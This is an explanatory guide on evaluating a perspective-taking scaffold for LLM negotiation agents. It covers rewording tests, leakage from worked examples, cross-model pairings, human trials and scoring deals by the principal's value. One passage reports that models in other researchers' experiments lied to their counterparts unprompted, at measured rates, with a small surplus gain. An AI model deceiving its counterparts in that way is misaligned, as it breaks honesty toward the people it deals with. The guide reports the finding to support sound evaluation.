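A scaffold may work only with the wording its builder had in mind. The simplest test is to change the wording while keeping the preferences the same. For example, the machine becomes an office lease, price becomes rent, and delivery becomes the move-in date. Each issue keeps its weight, so the best deals are worth the same as before, and any fall in the value Asha gets comes from the wording.

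The opposite test keeps the wording and changes the preferences. Suppose Ben's weights become 0.5 for price, 0.3 for warranty and 0.2 for delivery. The package of full price, early delivery and a middling warranty is now worth 0.35 to him instead of 0.65, and he should refuse it. If Asha's agent keeps proposing it, the agent has learned an answer that suited the old trials, perhaps from an example in the scaffold's prompts.

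Worked examples are a common source of such false gains. Saxena and colleagues compared examples about the test question's story with examples about other stories.

| Model and benchmark | No examples | Same story | Other stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Hi-ToM | 41.4% | 60.3% | 42.5% |
| Qwen, Hi-ToM | 40.7% | 60.6% | 48.2% |
| GPT-oss, Hi-ToM | 32.6% | 39.5% | 29.3% |
| Llama, OpenToM | 42.5% | 56.4% | 48.5% |
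| Qwen, OpenToM | 40.5% | 60.4% | 42.3% |
| GPT-oss, OpenToM | 35.6% | 28.9% | 27.8% |

Most of the gain disappeared when the examples came from other stories. Answers about the same story can contain facts that help with the test question, as Saxena and colleagues acknowledge. On SimpleToM and DynToM, switching to other stories changed accuracy by about five points at most. A negotiating agent will never have answered questions about the counterpart it is facing, so only the last column applies to it.

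The format of the messages also affects the results. Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment with numbers only, so agents could make and accept offers but not write to each other. The average share of surplus captured fell only from 95.4% to 92.8%, but the buyer's share in GPT-5-mini's negotiations rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. A method that reads the other side's statements would have no statements to read in such a market.

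*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites a reproduction study of the benchmark that contains the sports park. The study found that the results were sensitive to the choice of model and to the settings of the software framework around the agents.

### A different counterpart

Many experiments have a model negotiate with a copy of itself, which saves effort but can misrepresent how well the model bargains. The table shows the average share of the surplus that the three flagship models won in the supply-chain experiments.

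| Model | Buyer, against itself | Buyer, against the other two | Seller, against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91% | 60% | 27% |

When models played themselves, Qwen3-Max got the best result as a buyer because it was a weak seller. When they played each other, Gemini 3 Pro won the largest share in both roles. A scaffold for buyers tested only with Qwen3-Max on both sides would have looked useless, because the buyer had almost nothing left to gain.

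*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) pairs every model with every other in both roles. This reveals, for example, which models lead their opponents to accept deals worse than walking away, and a test with one opponent would miss that. Asha's builder needs only two or three counterpart models from different companies, with her agent selling in half the runs and buying in the other half. Only her agent should have the scaffold, because when both sides have it, as in the job negotiation Zhu and colleagues used, a higher joint surplus doesn't show who benefited.

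Some of these counterparts will mislead without being told to. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations between models, a language-model judge put the lie rate at 39.9% for Gemini 3 Pro, 33.9% for GPT-5.2 and 11.3% for Grok 4. Lying was associated with slightly better results, with the model that lied more getting a share of the surplus about 3.2 points higher at the largest possible gap in lie rates than at equal rates.

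The builder should also test the scaffold against a counterpart that misleads on purpose, whether about its priorities or about something else. For instance, the builder can instruct Ben's agent to claim Asha's priorities as Ben's own. Suppose the scaffold raises Asha's value from 0.55 to 0.70 against honest counterparts but lowers it to 0.50 against bluffers. The gain of 0.15 is three times the loss of 0.05, so the scaffold is worth using if fewer than three-quarters of counterparts bluff. An average over a test set with few bluffers would hide the loss against them.

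### Trials with people and in marketplaces

Zhu and colleagues also tested their scaffold against human counterparts. At the end of a negotiation course, business students each sold a property to a GPT-5 agent that was randomly assigned to have the scaffold or not. In a balanced set of 68 sessions, the agents won 60.3% of the surplus on average. They won somewhat more with the scaffold than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21).

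The agents beat the students by a statistically clearer margin with the scaffold than without it. This doesn't prove that the scaffold worked, because each test compares an agent with the students. Only the direct comparison between the two agents measures the scaffold's effect.

The trial was also too small to rule out a useful gain. When sessions with and without the scaffold were paired at random, the agent with the scaffold did better about 56% of the time, counting ties as half. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 400 sessions per agent. With 34 per agent, the trial could reliably detect a difference only if that figure was about 70% or higher.

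In the human trial with a baseline, the students and the agent bargained over price alone, so the agent had no preference weights to infer and a scaffold meant to reveal them was of little use. In a later exercise, 55 students negotiated a job offer with several issues against GPT-5, which always used the scaffold. The students won 53.8% of the surplus in the balanced part of that data, but there was no plain agent for comparison.

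Researchers have used marketplace experiments to study other questions. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market in which agents for synthetic customers look for restaurants or contractors and agents for synthetic businesses answer them. They compared plain agents, which alternate between reasoning and acting, with simple rules such as buying from the cheapest business with the right items. They did not compare plain agents with agents that used a perspective-taking scaffold.

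Their results do show what could hide such a scaffold's effect. Every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which gave speed of reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. An agent that takes the first offer doesn't need a careful estimate of what the seller would accept. Increasing the number of search results agents saw from three to 100 also lowered customers' total benefit, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

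Other trials involved real people as principals or counterparts. The Anthropic market compared stronger and weaker models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* summarises three more. Imas and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and varied the people who wrote its prompts, and found that differences between people carried over into their agents' deals. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) ran a competition in which 286 people wrote prompts for agents that held more than 180,000 negotiations. The prompts mattered a great deal, but the competition compared whole prompts, so it didn't isolate the effect of a perspective-taking step. Chen and Huang (2026) had human retailers bargain with language-model suppliers. The suppliers needed guidance about their minimum profit to behave stably.

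None of these marketplace and delegation trials compared a perspective-taking scaffold with a plain agent, so they don't show whether such a scaffold gets a real principal a better deal.

A trial to settle this would assign principals at random to one agent or the other. Real principals have no pay-off sheet, so the researchers would first ask each one to choose between pairs of possible contracts, to learn how much weight they give each term. Afterwards, each principal would judge the finished contract without knowing which agent had negotiated it.

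### Scoring the outcome for the principal

Agreement rates and estimates of Ben's weights are easier to measure than what Asha gets, but they can rise while her results get worse. Bansal and colleagues score a purchase from the customer's side:

Customer's benefit = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order includes everything the customer asked for and 0 if anything is missing. The value of a complete order is set at twice the average price of the items. If the items usually cost $20, a complete order is valued at $40, so a customer who pays $18 for it gains $22. A customer who pays $18 for an order that lacks one requirement loses $18. A count of completed deals would treat the two orders as equal successes.

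For Asha, the builder should score each deal by the value on her private sheet and count each failed negotiation as what she gets by walking away. If that is 0, a scaffolded agent that averages 0.75 per closed deal but closes only 80% of its negotiations gets her 0.60 overall. A plain agent that averages 0.65 per closed deal and closes 95% gets her 0.62.

The builder also has to check why negotiations fail. Zhu and colleagues required each agent to report the final deal in a fixed format, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so correctly in 61.9% of cases without the scaffold and 72.0% with it. If badly formatted deals count as failures, better formatting can look like better negotiating. Repairing the format in both conditions removes the problem.

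The other side's good opinion of an agent is a poor measure of the value the agent gets. The scaffold raised the reputation scores that a language-model judge gave the agents, for example from 0.641 to 0.664 for GPT-5. But in negotiations between plain agents, the side with the better reputation tended to win a smaller share of the surplus. Asha may still want a good reputation if she expects to deal with Ben again, and the builder can then report her reputation and her value as separate scores.

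The score should also use what Asha actually loses by waiting, whatever number the agent's prompt contains. Liang and Xu told each agent how patient both sides were. Changing this setting alone raised the buyer's average share from 40% when the buyer was much less patient to 71% when the seller was much less patient. The scaffolded and plain agents therefore need identical settings, or the comparison will measure the effect of patience. When the principal lost little by waiting, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt stated the principal's real patience, but five of the nine did better as buyers if the prompt understated it. The builder can therefore tune the number in the prompt, provided the score still uses Asha's real loss.
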